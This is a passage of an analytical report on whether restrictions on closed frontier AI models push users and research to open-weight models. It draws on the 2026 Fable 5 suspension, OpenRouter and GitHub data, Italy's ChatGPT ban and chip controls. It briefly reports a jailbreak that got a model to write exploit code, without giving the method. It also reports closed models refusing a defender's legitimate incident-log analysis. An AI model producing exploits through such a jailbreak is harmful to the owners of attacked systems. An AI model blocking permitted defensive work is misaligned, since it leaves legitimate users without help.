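None of these studies gives a leakage rate, which would require knowing how much of the foreign work took place because Americans had stopped. The American shortfall in Furman and colleagues' comparison grows if Americans do less research, but also if foreigners do more for unrelated reasons, such as Singapore's decision to invest heavily in the field. The evidence does bear on the second premise of the displacement argument, that capability work moves. American research fell sharply for about three years, and then much of it resumed in the United States with different funders.

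### Why the recombinant DNA moratorium held

In 1974 biologists restricted their own research. They had just learned to join DNA from different species and grow the result in bacteria. A committee led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter asking scientists worldwide to postpone certain experiments, such as those that might give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, or that used DNA from tumour viruses. In February 1975 about 140 people from many countries, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the moratorium with safety precautions that were stricter for riskier experiments.

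By most accounts laboratories kept to the moratorium, although no law required them to and a laboratory that broke it could have gained a lead. Several things probably kept the work from moving elsewhere. Few groups had mastered the techniques, and the people who led those groups had signed the letter or respected those who had. The request went to every country at once, so a scientist could not escape it by moving abroad. Public agencies funded most of the research, and the biotechnology industry hardly existed, so there were few private investors to fund it instead. The moratorium also lasted only about seven months and left most of the field open, so waiting was much easier than setting up a laboratory elsewhere.

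### Conditions that favour displacement

Furman and colleagues expected scientists to work around a funding rule most readily when the field is popular, other money is available and they disagree with the reasons for the rule. That expectation, the encryption case and the moratorium together suggest five conditions that make displacement more likely.

| Condition | Encryption exports | Stem cell funding | Recombinant DNA | Open-weight AI |
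|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying is cheap | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes for existing models, no for training new ones |
| Capable rivals are outside the restriction | Yes | Yes | Hardly any | Yes, but behind the frontier |
| The rule covers one jurisdiction | Largely | Yes | No | Usually |
| A lawful route stays open | Yes, abroad | Yes, with other money | Not for the postponed experiments | Depends on the restriction |
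| Those restricted reject the reasons | Mostly | Mostly | No | Divided |

A foreign cipher could fully replace an American one. The strength of Triple DES, a strengthened form of DES, lies in published mathematics, so anyone who programs it correctly gets the same protection in any country. While closed models lead, open-weight models can fully replace the best of them only for less demanding work.

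Most restrictions on frontier AI labs bind companies in one country or bloc, as the encryption and stem cell rules did. Every major producer country controlled encryption exports to some extent, but the American rules were strict enough that foreign sellers advertised the difference. Few countries restricted domestic use of encryption, according to the Global Internet Liberty Campaign's *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* (1999), so buyers could usually install a foreign product legally. Users can mostly do the same with foreign open-weight models today, although China has proposed export controls on its own models.

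The stem cell policy was unusually easy to work around because it withheld federal funding but left the research legal. Restrictions on frontier AI rarely work this way, since the leading closed labs depend on customers and investors rather than federal grants. A licensing rule or a ban on training restricts the activity itself, so a company cannot avoid it by finding other funding. For users, an order against a single model is closer to the stem cell policy because every other model remains legal. Such an order should therefore shift more use to other models than a rule that covers all models of the same capability.

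The moratorium shows that a voluntary pause can hold when nearly everyone able to do the work agrees with the reasons for pausing. The "Pacing the Frontier" petition suggests that AI companies' employees are less united against restrictions than stem cell researchers were in 2001. But the companies compete for revenue, unlike Berg's colleagues, and the petition does not bind them or any open-weight developer who disagrees.

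Encryption software was cheap to develop and copy. A doctoral student could write a new cipher on an ordinary computer, and a firm of a few hundred people could challenge Netscape and Microsoft in a niche. Open-weight models are also cheap to copy, and people who lack the hardware to run them can use an inference provider. The encryption case is therefore a fair guide to how restrictions on labs might push users to open-weight models, at least for tasks that existing open-weight models can do.

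The encryption case is a poor guide to displaced capability work, because the next model does not exist until someone has paid for its training and for the failed experiments along the way. Stem cell research is a closer comparison, because a scientist who lost federal support needed a new laboratory and new money. Tens of millions of dollars were enough to found a leading stem cell institute, but the best universities still took about three years to recover. An open-weight developer that already has the chips and staff could move faster. One that lacks them would need far more money than Harvard raised, and restricting another lab would not by itself provide that money.

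## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 as a test

In June 2026 the American government suspended Claude Fable 5, one of the leading closed models, for almost three weeks. Most restrictions on AI take effect slowly, so it is hard to tell what users would have done without them. This one began on a single evening, and people have since published data on what developers used before, during and after it. That makes it a useful test of the first premise of the displacement argument, that users who lose a closed model move to open-weight ones.

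### The directive and its reversal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Late in the afternoon of Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to either model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes it as a licence requirement, because Anthropic would have needed a licence to supply any foreign person. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Its other models stayed on sale, the strongest of which was Claude Opus 4.8.

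The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. The government acted after Amazon researchers found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests to get around a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that exploited one.

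Anthropic complied but objected. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that every model has narrow jailbreaks of this kind, and that recalling models because of them would halt nearly all new releases. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. Its later *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. If it is right, an attacker who wanted this particular help could still have got it from a free download.

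The government restored access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with an additional filter, which sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8. At first, subscribers could use only half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5.

Accounts of the suspension give its length as 18 or 19 days. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, counts 19, from the directive on 12 June to the return of access on 1 July. *Quantitative Analysis*, a July 2026 post on a personal website, gives 18, which fits the time until the government lifted the controls. But the post dates the lifting to 1 July and the return of access to 3 July. Neither date matches Anthropic's or fits a count of 18.

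### The launch of GLM-5.2

Late on 13 June, the day after the directive, the founder of Z.ai announced GLM-5.2, a new open-weight model. Z.ai had not yet published the weights or any benchmark results, according to The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026). Z.ai opened the API on 16 June and released the weights under the MIT licence a day later. The model has 744 billion weights and came second to Opus 4.8 on three benchmarks of long coding tasks, according to *Zhipu's GLM-5.2 is the new top open model*. It cost about a tenth as much as Fable 5.

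Z.ai used the suspension to promote itself, with a post about choosing a different path "at a time when some frontier models can suddenly become unavailable" (quoted in Gordon, 2026, *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*). Z.ai's shares rose by more than 30% on the following Monday, but they had been climbing steeply since January, and the new model alone might explain the jump.

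Z.ai may have brought the announcement forward, but it cannot have trained the model in a day. GLM-5.2 would have come out at about that time even if Fable 5 had stayed on sale, and a cheap new model normally attracts users. Any growth in GLM's use in late June therefore has at least two possible causes, the suspension and the release of GLM-5.2.

### Traffic on OpenRouter

*Quantitative Analysis* uses daily OpenRouter data on prompt tokens, the text that users send to models, to work out who gained from the suspension. Anthropic's share fell from 20.7% in the week of Fable 5's release to 17.6% in the last full week of the suspension, while GLM's rose from zero to 6.7%. The post concludes that GLM took most of the share that Anthropic lost.

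Its own figures give a different picture once the shares are converted into amounts of text and the daily counts for GLM are added up:

| Week in June 2026 | All traffic (trillion tokens) | Anthropic's share | Anthropic's traffic (trillion tokens) | GLM's share as published | GLM's share from daily counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 (before Fable 5) | 24 | 19.1% | 4.6 | 0% | 1.8% |
| 9–15 (release and directive) | 29 | 20.7% | 5.95 | 0% | 1.3% |
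| 16–22 (suspension) | 32 | 17.7% | 5.7 | 4.7% | about 8% |
| 23–29 (suspension) | 32 | 17.6% | 5.6 | 6.7% | about 7% |

Anthropic's traffic in the last week was more than a fifth above its level before Fable 5's release. Its share fell because total traffic had grown by a third. Anthropic's traffic was about 0.3 trillion tokens lower than in the release week, when many people were trying the new model. It might have kept growing if Fable 5 had remained available. At 20.7% of the last week's traffic, Anthropic would have had 6.6 trillion tokens, 1.0 trillion more than it did.

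GLM's published share of zero is wrong. According to the post's daily figures, the older GLM-5.1 was handling about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, nearly 2% of all traffic. The published shares match the traffic of GLM-5.2 alone. With both versions included, GLM gained about 1.9 trillion tokens a week between the release week and the last one. Anthropic's loss of 0.3 trillion could account for a sixth of that gain at most, and even the hypothetical shortfall of 1.0 trillion for only about half. OpenAI's traffic rose by about 0.6 trillion over the same fortnight, so some of Anthropic's users may simply have gone to another closed developer. (OpenAI's total may include its open-weight gpt-oss models.)

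The daily figures also cast doubt on whether the suspension was the main cause of GLM's growth. If the loss of Fable 5 had immediately sent many developers to GLM, GLM-5.1 should have gained traffic in the three days before GLM-5.2 became available. Instead its traffic fell to 42 billion tokens on Saturday and 36 billion on Sunday, and was only 50 billion on Monday. GLM's traffic jumped on Tuesday 16 June, when the API for GLM-5.2 opened. It peaked at 600 billion tokens the next day and then settled at about 330 billion. That looks more like excitement about a launch than a steady migration. But perhaps people who had lost Fable 5 did not think GLM-5.1 was good enough and waited for a better model, in which case both the suspension and the launch contributed to the growth.

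The post also probably did not count the same set of models each week. It tracked 446 models, yet the eight companies in its table account for 99.9% of traffic in the release week and 95.2% in the last week. The remaining companies are very unlikely to have grown from 0.1% to nearly 5% in two weeks. Among the eight companies alone, Anthropic's share fell from 20.7% to 18.5%, a smaller drop than the published one. This problem affects Anthropic's absolute traffic less, because any missing models would have lowered the total but raised Anthropic's share in proportion.

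OpenRouter's own figures would be a better source, but its public rankings cover only the latest day, week or month. OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026) also states that the rankings cover only the traffic OpenRouter routes. They would therefore exclude a subscriber who lost Fable 5 in Anthropic's own app and switched to Opus 4.8 there, or a company that downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers. Tokens are also a poor measure of work. In one comparison that *Quantitative Analysis* cites, GLM-5.2 used about 42,000 tokens where GPT-5.5 used 16,000, so a task that moved from GPT-5.5 to GLM-5.2 would count for more than twice as much.

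### Where Fable 5's users went

OpenRouter's totals cannot show whether the people who lost Fable 5 were the ones who took up GLM. Hua followed individual developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store code and propose changes to it. A proposed change is called a pull request, and merging it adds it to the project. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can add the model's name to the changes it helps write. From these labels, Hua found 297 developers who had used Fable 5 during the three days it was available, and 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 around that time but never Fable 5.

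The second group is a control, as RNAi research was in the stem cell comparison. Hua compared the change in each group's results between periods and allowed for lasting differences between developers, such as some having stricter colleagues.

While they had Fable 5, the 297 developers used it for 82.3% of their Claude-labelled pull requests. During the suspension, 74.6% of their Claude-labelled pull requests carried an Opus 4.8 label and 0.9% carried a Fable 5 label.

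Losing the model made little measurable difference to the developers' work. The share of pull requests merged within seven days was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to +4.3 points, so the model may have had no effect. The developers kept opening about five pull requests a day each. Merging is a crude measure, because more than 90% of pull requests were merged in every period, and in a sample that Hua checked, authors had merged 95% themselves, so a modest fall in quality could easily have gone unnoticed. Still, developers who can work much as before have little reason to look for a new supplier.

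Hua calculated the 74.6% figure only from pull requests with a Claude label, so it shows which Claude model people chose if they still used Claude and labelled the work. It does not show that most users moved to another closed model. If a developer switched to GLM-5.2 in another coding tool, their pull requests would have no Claude label and would not be counted. The figure would be just as high if half of the developers had moved to open-weight models.

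Labelled pull requests were also a small part of the total. Of the 253 developers in the Fable 5 group who opened pull requests during the suspension, only 84 opened one with a Claude label. These labels appeared on 16.5% of the group's pull requests in the three days after Fable 5's release, 6.7% during the suspension and 8.1% afterwards. Opus 4.8 accounted for 74.6% of the labelled pull requests during the suspension, so it can be identified in only about 5% of all the group's pull requests from that period. For most of the rest, nobody can tell which AI model the developers used, if any.

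These percentages give a rough idea of how much switching could have gone undetected. In the release days, about 13.6% of the group's pull requests named Fable 5 and 2.9% had another Claude label. During the suspension, other Claude labels rose to about 6.6%, and this increase replaced just over a quarter of the lost Fable 5 work. The rest could have gone to open-weight models, to OpenAI's closed models, to Claude without a label, or to no model at all. The data are therefore consistent with a leakage rate anywhere between zero and nearly three quarters.

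The true rate is probably nearer the bottom of that range. Claude labels had also appeared on 6.7% of the group's pull requests before Fable 5 came out. Developers seem to have used Claude more, or labelled its use more often, while trying the new model, and then gone back to their earlier habits.

Many of them did not return to Fable 5 when they could. In the first two weeks of July, only 26.9% of their Claude-labelled pull requests named it. Another 33.7% named no model, mostly from a single developer with a custom label, which explains part of the shortfall. Among pull requests that did name a model, Fable 5's share was about 41%. Anthropic had also released Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 June, and subscribers had a reason to save Fable 5 for difficult tasks because their use of it was limited. Low use of Fable 5 in July is therefore poor evidence that its users had left for open-weight models.

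### What the two sources show about leakage

Neither source gives a leakage rate. OpenRouter's totals include open-weight models but don't show who switched to them. Hua's data cover the people who lost access to Fable 5, but don't record whether they started using open-weight models.

The OpenRouter data and the labelled pull requests do agree that people used Anthropic's models at least as much during the suspension as before Fable 5 was released. The order ended the additional use that Fable 5 had attracted for a few days, but there is no sign that it drove away Anthropic's existing customers in large numbers. Some of the additional use may have moved to GLM-5.2. Both sources mainly cover ordinary users, chiefly software developers, so they cannot show whether malicious users switched, which matters most for the break-even condition.

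OpenRouter could narrow the range considerably, because it can follow the same account across many models. It could compare accounts that used Fable 5 between 9 and 12 June with similar accounts that did not, and measure how much of each group's traffic went to GLM-5.2 a week later. The launch of GLM-5.2 would have attracted both groups, so the difference would be a reasonable estimate of how much the suspension added to GLM-5.2's share.

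### Why a longer or wider ban could differ

Users who lost Fable 5 had a convenient substitute in Opus 4.8, which was available from the same company through the same account. Opus 4.8 solved 69.2% of the problems on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of programming ability, against 80.0% for Fable 5. Willison (2026) describes a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting every minute on the evening of the directive. The greeting failed at 9:59 p.m. in Washington, and he received an error message with an instruction to use Opus 4.8. Other closed developers were also still operating, and Gordon reports that Japan was considering OpenAI's models to strengthen its cyber defences.

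A ban on all frontier models would remove the best models of Anthropic's closed rivals as well as its own. If it also covered models as capable as Opus 4.8, a developer who wanted the strongest coding model still available might well choose GLM-5.2. Hua suspects that Fable 5's absence made little difference because developers mostly give AI tasks that older models can already do. If so, a good open-weight model can probably do many of those tasks too, and a wide ban could cause much more leakage than the June suspension did. Users would have no substitute for work that only the best closed models can do, so some of that use would stop.

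The short suspension also kept switching low. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few businesses had built anything around it. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and said it was working to restore access, which encouraged customers to wait. Switching a business to another model can also take longer than 19 days. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check their data rules, customer commitments and testing procedures before sending work to another model. Even on OpenRouter, where switching is technically easy, only 35.8% of applications used two or more models in a month, according to *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026). The others would have had to test a replacement before switching.

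Over a longer ban, businesses would have time to do that testing, and open-weight models could improve while the permitted closed models stayed the same. Opus 4.8 was a good substitute in June partly because GLM-5.2 had not yet overtaken it. A year later, users might prefer a newer open-weight model even if Opus 4.8 were still on sale.

A short suspension can also have effects after it ends. Paul Triolo, a consultant whom Gordon interviewed, expected companies and governments to explore models from outside the United States until Washington explained how it would judge frontier models. Woodward and Rogoyski advise countries without a frontier developer to keep open-weight models as one of several precautions, alongside negotiated guarantees of access to closed ones. A government that follows this advice may take months to choose a model and set up the hardware. It would be switching because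 of the risk of another suspension, but data from June and July would not show the switch.

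## Other evidence that users switch, and why

Use of open-weight models was growing long before the government suspended Fable 5. The reasons for that growth matter, because a company that switches to save money or to keep its data on its own servers does not add to leakage.

### Chinese models on OpenRouter

Journalists usually illustrate the growth with the share of OpenRouter traffic that goes to Chinese models. Park, at the news site Forkast, cites figures that CNBC published in July 2026 for US business customers. Chinese models handled 4.5% of these customers' tokens in the first half of 2025 and at least 30% in every week from 8 February 2026, with a peak of 46%. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) reports higher shares for American companies, with about 60% from Bloomberg, and 63% from GuruFocus for the first week of July. The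 4.5% and 63% figures come from different series, so a rise from one to the other would mix the two. CNBC's figures alone show a tenfold increase from the first half of 2025 to the peak.

The suspension of Fable 5 cannot have started this growth, because the share had passed 30% four months earlier. Companies were also moving to cheaper Chinese models before Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

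The Chinese share is an imperfect measure of open-weight use because it can include closed models, such as Alibaba's older Max line, and leaves out open-weight models from Mistral, Nvidia and OpenAI. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, counted open models from every country and found that their share of OpenRouter's tokens stayed below 30% throughout 2025 and fell after August. Most of the growth therefore came in 2026, when Chinese models alone passed 30% among American businesses.

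OpenRouter is a poor sample of the wider market. According to TBPN Digest's *Chinese open-source models dominate OpenRouter charts* (2026), it carries only 1–2% of the world's language-model tokens (an estimate the article does not explain) and attracts people who favour open models. Such a bias is likely because OpenRouter charges customers a 5.5% fee when they buy credit, and in return lets them compare many models and inference providers through one connection. A company that uses only Claude gains little from this and can avoid the fee by buying from Anthropic. However, OpenRouter's figures also omit self-hosted models, which biases them against open models.

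Token counts also exaggerate the shift. Dataconomy reports that developer tools offered MiniMax M2.5, a Chinese model, for free, which raised its token count. Programming grew from 11% of OpenRouter's tokens to over half during 2025, and coding agents, which carry out many steps on their own, process far more text than a person typing questions. A few heavy users can therefore change the shares considerably. And because open models are cheap, their share of tokens is much larger than their share of spending. If Chinese models handle 60% of tokens at a tenth of the price, they account for only 6 / (6 + 40), or 13%, of spending.

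### Spending and download counts

Payment records suggest a more modest shift among businesses. Ramp, a company that handles business spending, publishes an index based on its customers' payments for AI. Fortune (2026) reports that the share of Ramp's AI-buying customers that paid for model-serving platforms, which give access to open and Chinese models, rose from 4.5% in January 2026 to 6.1% in July. The index counts companies regardless of how much each one uses, so a firm that sends one trial request counts as much as one that moves all its work. It misses companies that download weights and run them on hardware they already own, and it could also miss those that get open models from their usual cloud supplier. Ramp's customers may not be typical of American businesses either.

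Download counts do, in principle, cover self-hosted models. BestHub's *Chinese LLMs Surge Ahead* reports that Alibaba's Qwen overtook Meta's Llama as the most downloaded family on Hugging Face by September 2025 and had passed a billion downloads by January 2026. But downloads are a poor measure of use. Automated systems may fetch the same file every time they start a new server, while an inference provider can download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers. Small models that run on a laptop also count as much as large ones that could replace Claude. And Qwen overtaking Llama doesn't show that anyone left a closed model, because both families are open-weight.

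### What a task costs

Price is the most obvious reason to switch. In mid-2026, GPT-5.5 cost $5.00 per million input tokens and DeepSeek's V4 Flash cost $0.14, according to Park, which made GPT-5.5 about 36 times as expensive.

The real gap is usually smaller, because cheaper models tend to need more tokens for the same work. In the comparison that *Quantitative Analysis* cites, GLM-5.2 used about 2.6 times as many tokens as GPT-5.5. If V4 Flash also needed 2.6 times as many, it would read 5.2 million tokens for about $0.73, and GPT-5.5 would cost 14 times as much instead of 36 times. This calculation leaves out output tokens, which developers charge for separately and at a higher rate.

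The cost of a whole piece of work is a better comparison. CNBC, as relayed by PixelMind AI, put the cost of running a standard set of test tasks once at about $4,811 with Claude, $1,071 with DeepSeek and $948 with Kimi. Claude therefore cost about four and a half to five times as much as the Chinese models. Some open-weight models offer smaller savings. The investor Tunguz assumed nine input tokens for every output token and found that the median leading open-weight model was only about 15% cheaper than GPT-5.2. The cheapest, V4 Flash, was about 90% cheaper.

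A cheap model may not save money if it fails and someone has to repeat the work. Ali Ghodsi, the chief executive of the software company Databricks, told CNBC that companies send most of their work to a cheap open model and only the hardest part to OpenAI or Anthropic. If a company sent all the test tasks to Kimi and then had Claude redo a tenth of them, it would pay $948 plus about $481, or roughly 30% of the cost of using Claude throughout. The company would rely on Kimi for most of its work but remain Anthropic's customer, and losing Claude would mainly affect its difficult tasks.

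### How demand responds to price and capability

Lower prices alone did not lead most users to choose open models in 2025. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar benchmark scores, yet their share of OpenRouter's tokens never reached 30% that year. Users apparently valued something that the benchmarks do not measure, such as reliability or performance on their particular task.

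Economists measure the response to price as an elasticity, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. Two estimates from OpenRouter data differ widely. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens, compared prices and use across models and found an elasticity of 0.05 to 0.07. This comparison mixes the effect of price with that of quality, since expensive models are often popular because they are better. Demirer and colleagues tracked daily changes in the prices that different providers charged for the same model and found an elasticity just above one. Some of the use a provider gains by cutting its price may come from rival providers of the same model, so the figure does not measure movement from closed to open models.

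Neither estimate can predict the effect of a ban, because a ban works like an infinite price rise for one product, far outside the range of prices in either dataset. The effect would depend mainly on which product people consider the closest substitute.

Demirer and colleagues found that when Anthropic released a new model in its mid-priced Sonnet line, it replaced mainly the use of earlier Sonnet models and had little effect on other companies' models. This fits the behaviour of the developers in Hua's data, whose labelled work mostly moved to Opus 4.8 when they lost Fable 5. Anthropic's customers seem to stay with Anthropic as long as it offers a suitable model. However, users may respond differently to the removal of a model than to the release of a new one.

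The choice also depends on the task. Programmers mostly used models close to the frontier, while people doing translation or role-play used much weaker ones. As prices fell, many users moved to more capable models rather than spending less. The token-weighted median capability score of the models in use rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025, according to a passage from the paper's later journal version that asator quotes in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*. Restricting frontier models would therefore inconvenience programmers most, and they would also be the hardest to satisfy with a weaker open model. But the quality gap between open and frontier models has narrowed since then. MiniMax M2.5 scored 80.2% on the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Verified, against 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, as Dataconomy reports.

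Switching for price can make later displacement easier. In mid-2025, about half of firms still used a single model in a given month, and most of the others relied on one model for more than 90% of their use, according to Demirer and colleagues. A firm that has since started using Kimi to save money has already checked its contracts, connected the model to its software and learned where the model fails. If Claude then became unavailable, the firm could move more work to Kimi within hours, and only this second move would count as leakage.

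### Italy's ChatGPT ban

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT from 1 April 2023 on privacy grounds and lifted the ban late that month, after OpenAI responded to its concerns. Two teams of economists used GitHub activity to study what Italian software developers did without ChatGPT.

*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) compared developers in Italy with similar ones in France and Portugal, from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it, by counting new projects, saved changes to code, and pull requests. Italian output fell by 6.4% relative to the other two countries during the ban and then recovered. Output fell by 15.2% among developers with the newest accounts but did not change significantly among more experienced ones. If everyone had found an equally good replacement, output should not have fallen, so the result suggests that some use stopped.

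Some developers may have switched to GitHub Copilot, a closed coding assistant that is based on OpenAI's technology and stayed available. To check, Bonabi and colleagues compared projects in programming languages that Copilot fully supported with projects in other languages. Output fell by 5.2% in the first group and 8.5% in the second. They consider these effects similar and find no evidence of substantial switching. Switching would make the drop smaller in the first group, as it was, but the estimates are too imprecise to tell whether a modest number of developers switched.

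The other team, Kreitmeir and Raschky, changed its conclusions as it collected more data. Its April 2023 paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, reported that Italian developers who listed an employer or other organisation were about 50% less likely to release finished software in the first two working days of the ban. The revised paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), instead analysed more than 36,000 developers over four working days before the ban and four after it started, and found no significant overall effect on output. Less experienced developers were about 10% more likely to be active in the first two working days, perhaps because they no longer had to deal with ChatGPT's mistakes.

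The two teams therefore disagree about beginners. The short window in the revised paper does not explain this, because Bonabi and colleagues also found that overall output fell by 8.7% in the first week alone. The teams used different comparison countries and measures of output, and the effect on beginners remains unsettled.

Both teams found signs that people bypassed the ban. In their first paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky estimated that it raised Google searches in Italy for virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be in another country. On a 100-point scale, searches rose by 52 points on the first working day and by 21 points on average over the week. Use of Tor bridges, unlisted entry points to a network that hides a user's location, rose by about a tenth. These figures cover all Italian internet users and don't measure how many reached ChatGPT. Many employers also ban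 VPNs and Tor on work computers.

Users could hardly have moved to an open-weight model during the ban. Bonabi and colleagues date the public release of Meta's Llama to July 2023, after the ban had ended. They also say that Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude were not yet available in Europe, whereas Kreitmeir and Raschky say that Italians could still use both. Bonabi and colleagues' account is more convincing because they give specific European launch dates.

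Italy's ChatGPT block is therefore good evidence that some people bypass a restriction and others go without, but it can't show how many would choose open weights today. Bypassing it was unusually easy because ChatGPT still worked in every neighbouring country. A VPN would not have helped anyone reach Fable 5 in June 2026, because Anthropic had withdrawn it everywhere.

### Blocks on Chinese users

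OpenAI's block on China left developers there with more alternatives than Italians had. In July 2024 the company began blocking API traffic from China, which had never been on its list of supported countries. Microsoft continued to offer OpenAI's models to eligible business customers in China through its Azure cloud, so some customers could keep using the same models under a different contract. Chinese developers, including Alibaba and Baidu, also offered free tokens to anyone who switched to them. These rivals evidently saw an opportunity, but we can't tell from their offers how many customers accepted. Baidu's Ernie models were closed at the time, so a customer who left OpenAI for Baidu would not have moved to open weights.

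Anthropic's rule of September 2025 bars companies that are more than half owned from China or another unsupported country, wherever they operate. A Chinese-owned company in Singapore cannot get around the rule by using a VPN to hide its location, but it might buy access through an intermediary or switch to another closed developer. Many of the strongest Chinese models were already open-weight when Anthropic introduced the rule, so a company that chose a Chinese replacement was more likely to get an open-weight model than it would have been in 2024. The rule alone is not evidence of which route companies took.

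### Refusals after the Hugging Face break-in

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 led to a clear case of a user switching models because of refusals. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company says it needed AI to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. Staff first sent the material to closed frontier models through their APIs. The log was full of real attack commands and malicious code, and the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* names the models as Claude Opus and Fable.

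Hugging Face then moved the whole analysis to GLM-5.2, running on its own hardware, and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. The refusal clearly caused this switch, since the company had tried closed models first and says it left them because of the refusal.

Hugging Face describes privacy as a second benefit of using the open-weight model. Running GLM-5.2 internally kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials referenced in the log inside the company. Hugging Face had been willing to send the same material to outside developers, so privacy alone had not made it switch.

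One company's experience can't show how often this happens. Hugging Face is also unusual because it distributes open-weight models and had the staff and hardware to run a very large one. It has a commercial interest in the story, but it wrote that the episode was no argument against safety measures on hosted models and that it was sharing its experience with their developers. If those developers could verify security teams and relax the filters for them, defenders would have less reason to switch to open-weight models.

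Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves and test it before an incident. A company that does this because it fears refusals will also have a replacement ready if a government suspends the closed model it normally uses.

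## Whether research, talent and money follow

A user can switch to an open-weight model in minutes, but someone has to train that model first. The displacement argument's second premise is that restricting closed labs would also shift this work to open-weight developers. Training a leading open-weight model takes chips, skilled researchers, a lot of money and a reason to release the weights. A restriction speeds up these developers only if it gives them more of something they lack.

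### Chips

The cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to estimates that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. On that trend, a single run will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips, a typical size for frontier work in 2026, costs $3 billion to $5 billion.

DeepSeek's R1 is the best-known evidence that a developer can build a strong model with far fewer resources. In October 2022 the United States banned exports of Nvidia's best AI chips to China. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers the H800, which calculated about as fast as its H100 but exchanged data with other chips more slowly, until the United States banned that too in October 2023. DeepSeek reported that it trained V3, the model R1 is based on, on 2,048 H800s, and that the final run would have cost about $5.6 million at rental prices. That figure excludes staff,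 earlier experiments and the price of the chips. When R1 came out in January 2025, it roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and programming.

DeepSeek's R1 shows that chip controls did not stop a Chinese developer from getting close to the frontier. It is weak evidence that capability work moves when governments restrict closed labs, because the controls restricted DeepSeek, not OpenAI.

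Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips began renting them abroad. An American rule of October 2023 banned chip exports to third countries if the buyer was headquartered in China, but it did not expressly mention renting out computing time (*BIS Buys a New Toaster*, The National Law Review, 2026). Data centres multiplied in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, and Chinese firms came to dominate the region's rental market, according to Garcia Herrero's *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (2026).

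In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS 2026) announced a rule to stop companies getting around the export controls through data centres in third countries. The rule took effect on 19 November. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know gives a Chinese-owned company more than a set amount of computing power, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The limit corresponds to roughly 750 H100s. At a realistic 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, a cluster of that size would take about two years to perform the 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP calculated earlier for a model shaped like Kimi K3.1 Pro.

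The chip rule can hardly explain the delay that had already happened at Z.ai, though news reports have linked the two. On 26 November, when the rule was a week old, Reuters reported that Z.ai had not yet released GLM-5.5, a model of roughly three trillion parameters planned for that month. The Business Times ran the story as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. One source blamed the delay partly on American companies' defences against distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers. The source said only that the chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* wrongly says that Reuters attributed the delay to the loss of chips.

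The rule threatens Moonshot more directly, because Moonshot rents the chips it trains on and prefers overseas providers. A person who knows its operations told Reuters that losing all overseas computing could lengthen the time between major releases from six months to a year or more, and that Chinese data centres could not make up the shortfall. Kimi K4 might then not appear until mid-2027. These are forecasts from anonymous sources, and Moonshot did not comment.

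Other Chinese developers are less exposed. Paul Triolo says in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on overseas data centres, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to train on its Ascend chips. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT is much slower than Nvidia's Rubin R200, with a peak of 2 quadrillion operations a second against 50 quadrillion, according to Tom's Hardware. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that he expects the gap with American models to widen in the near term, though the switch to domestic chips could eventually make Chinese developers harder to restrict.

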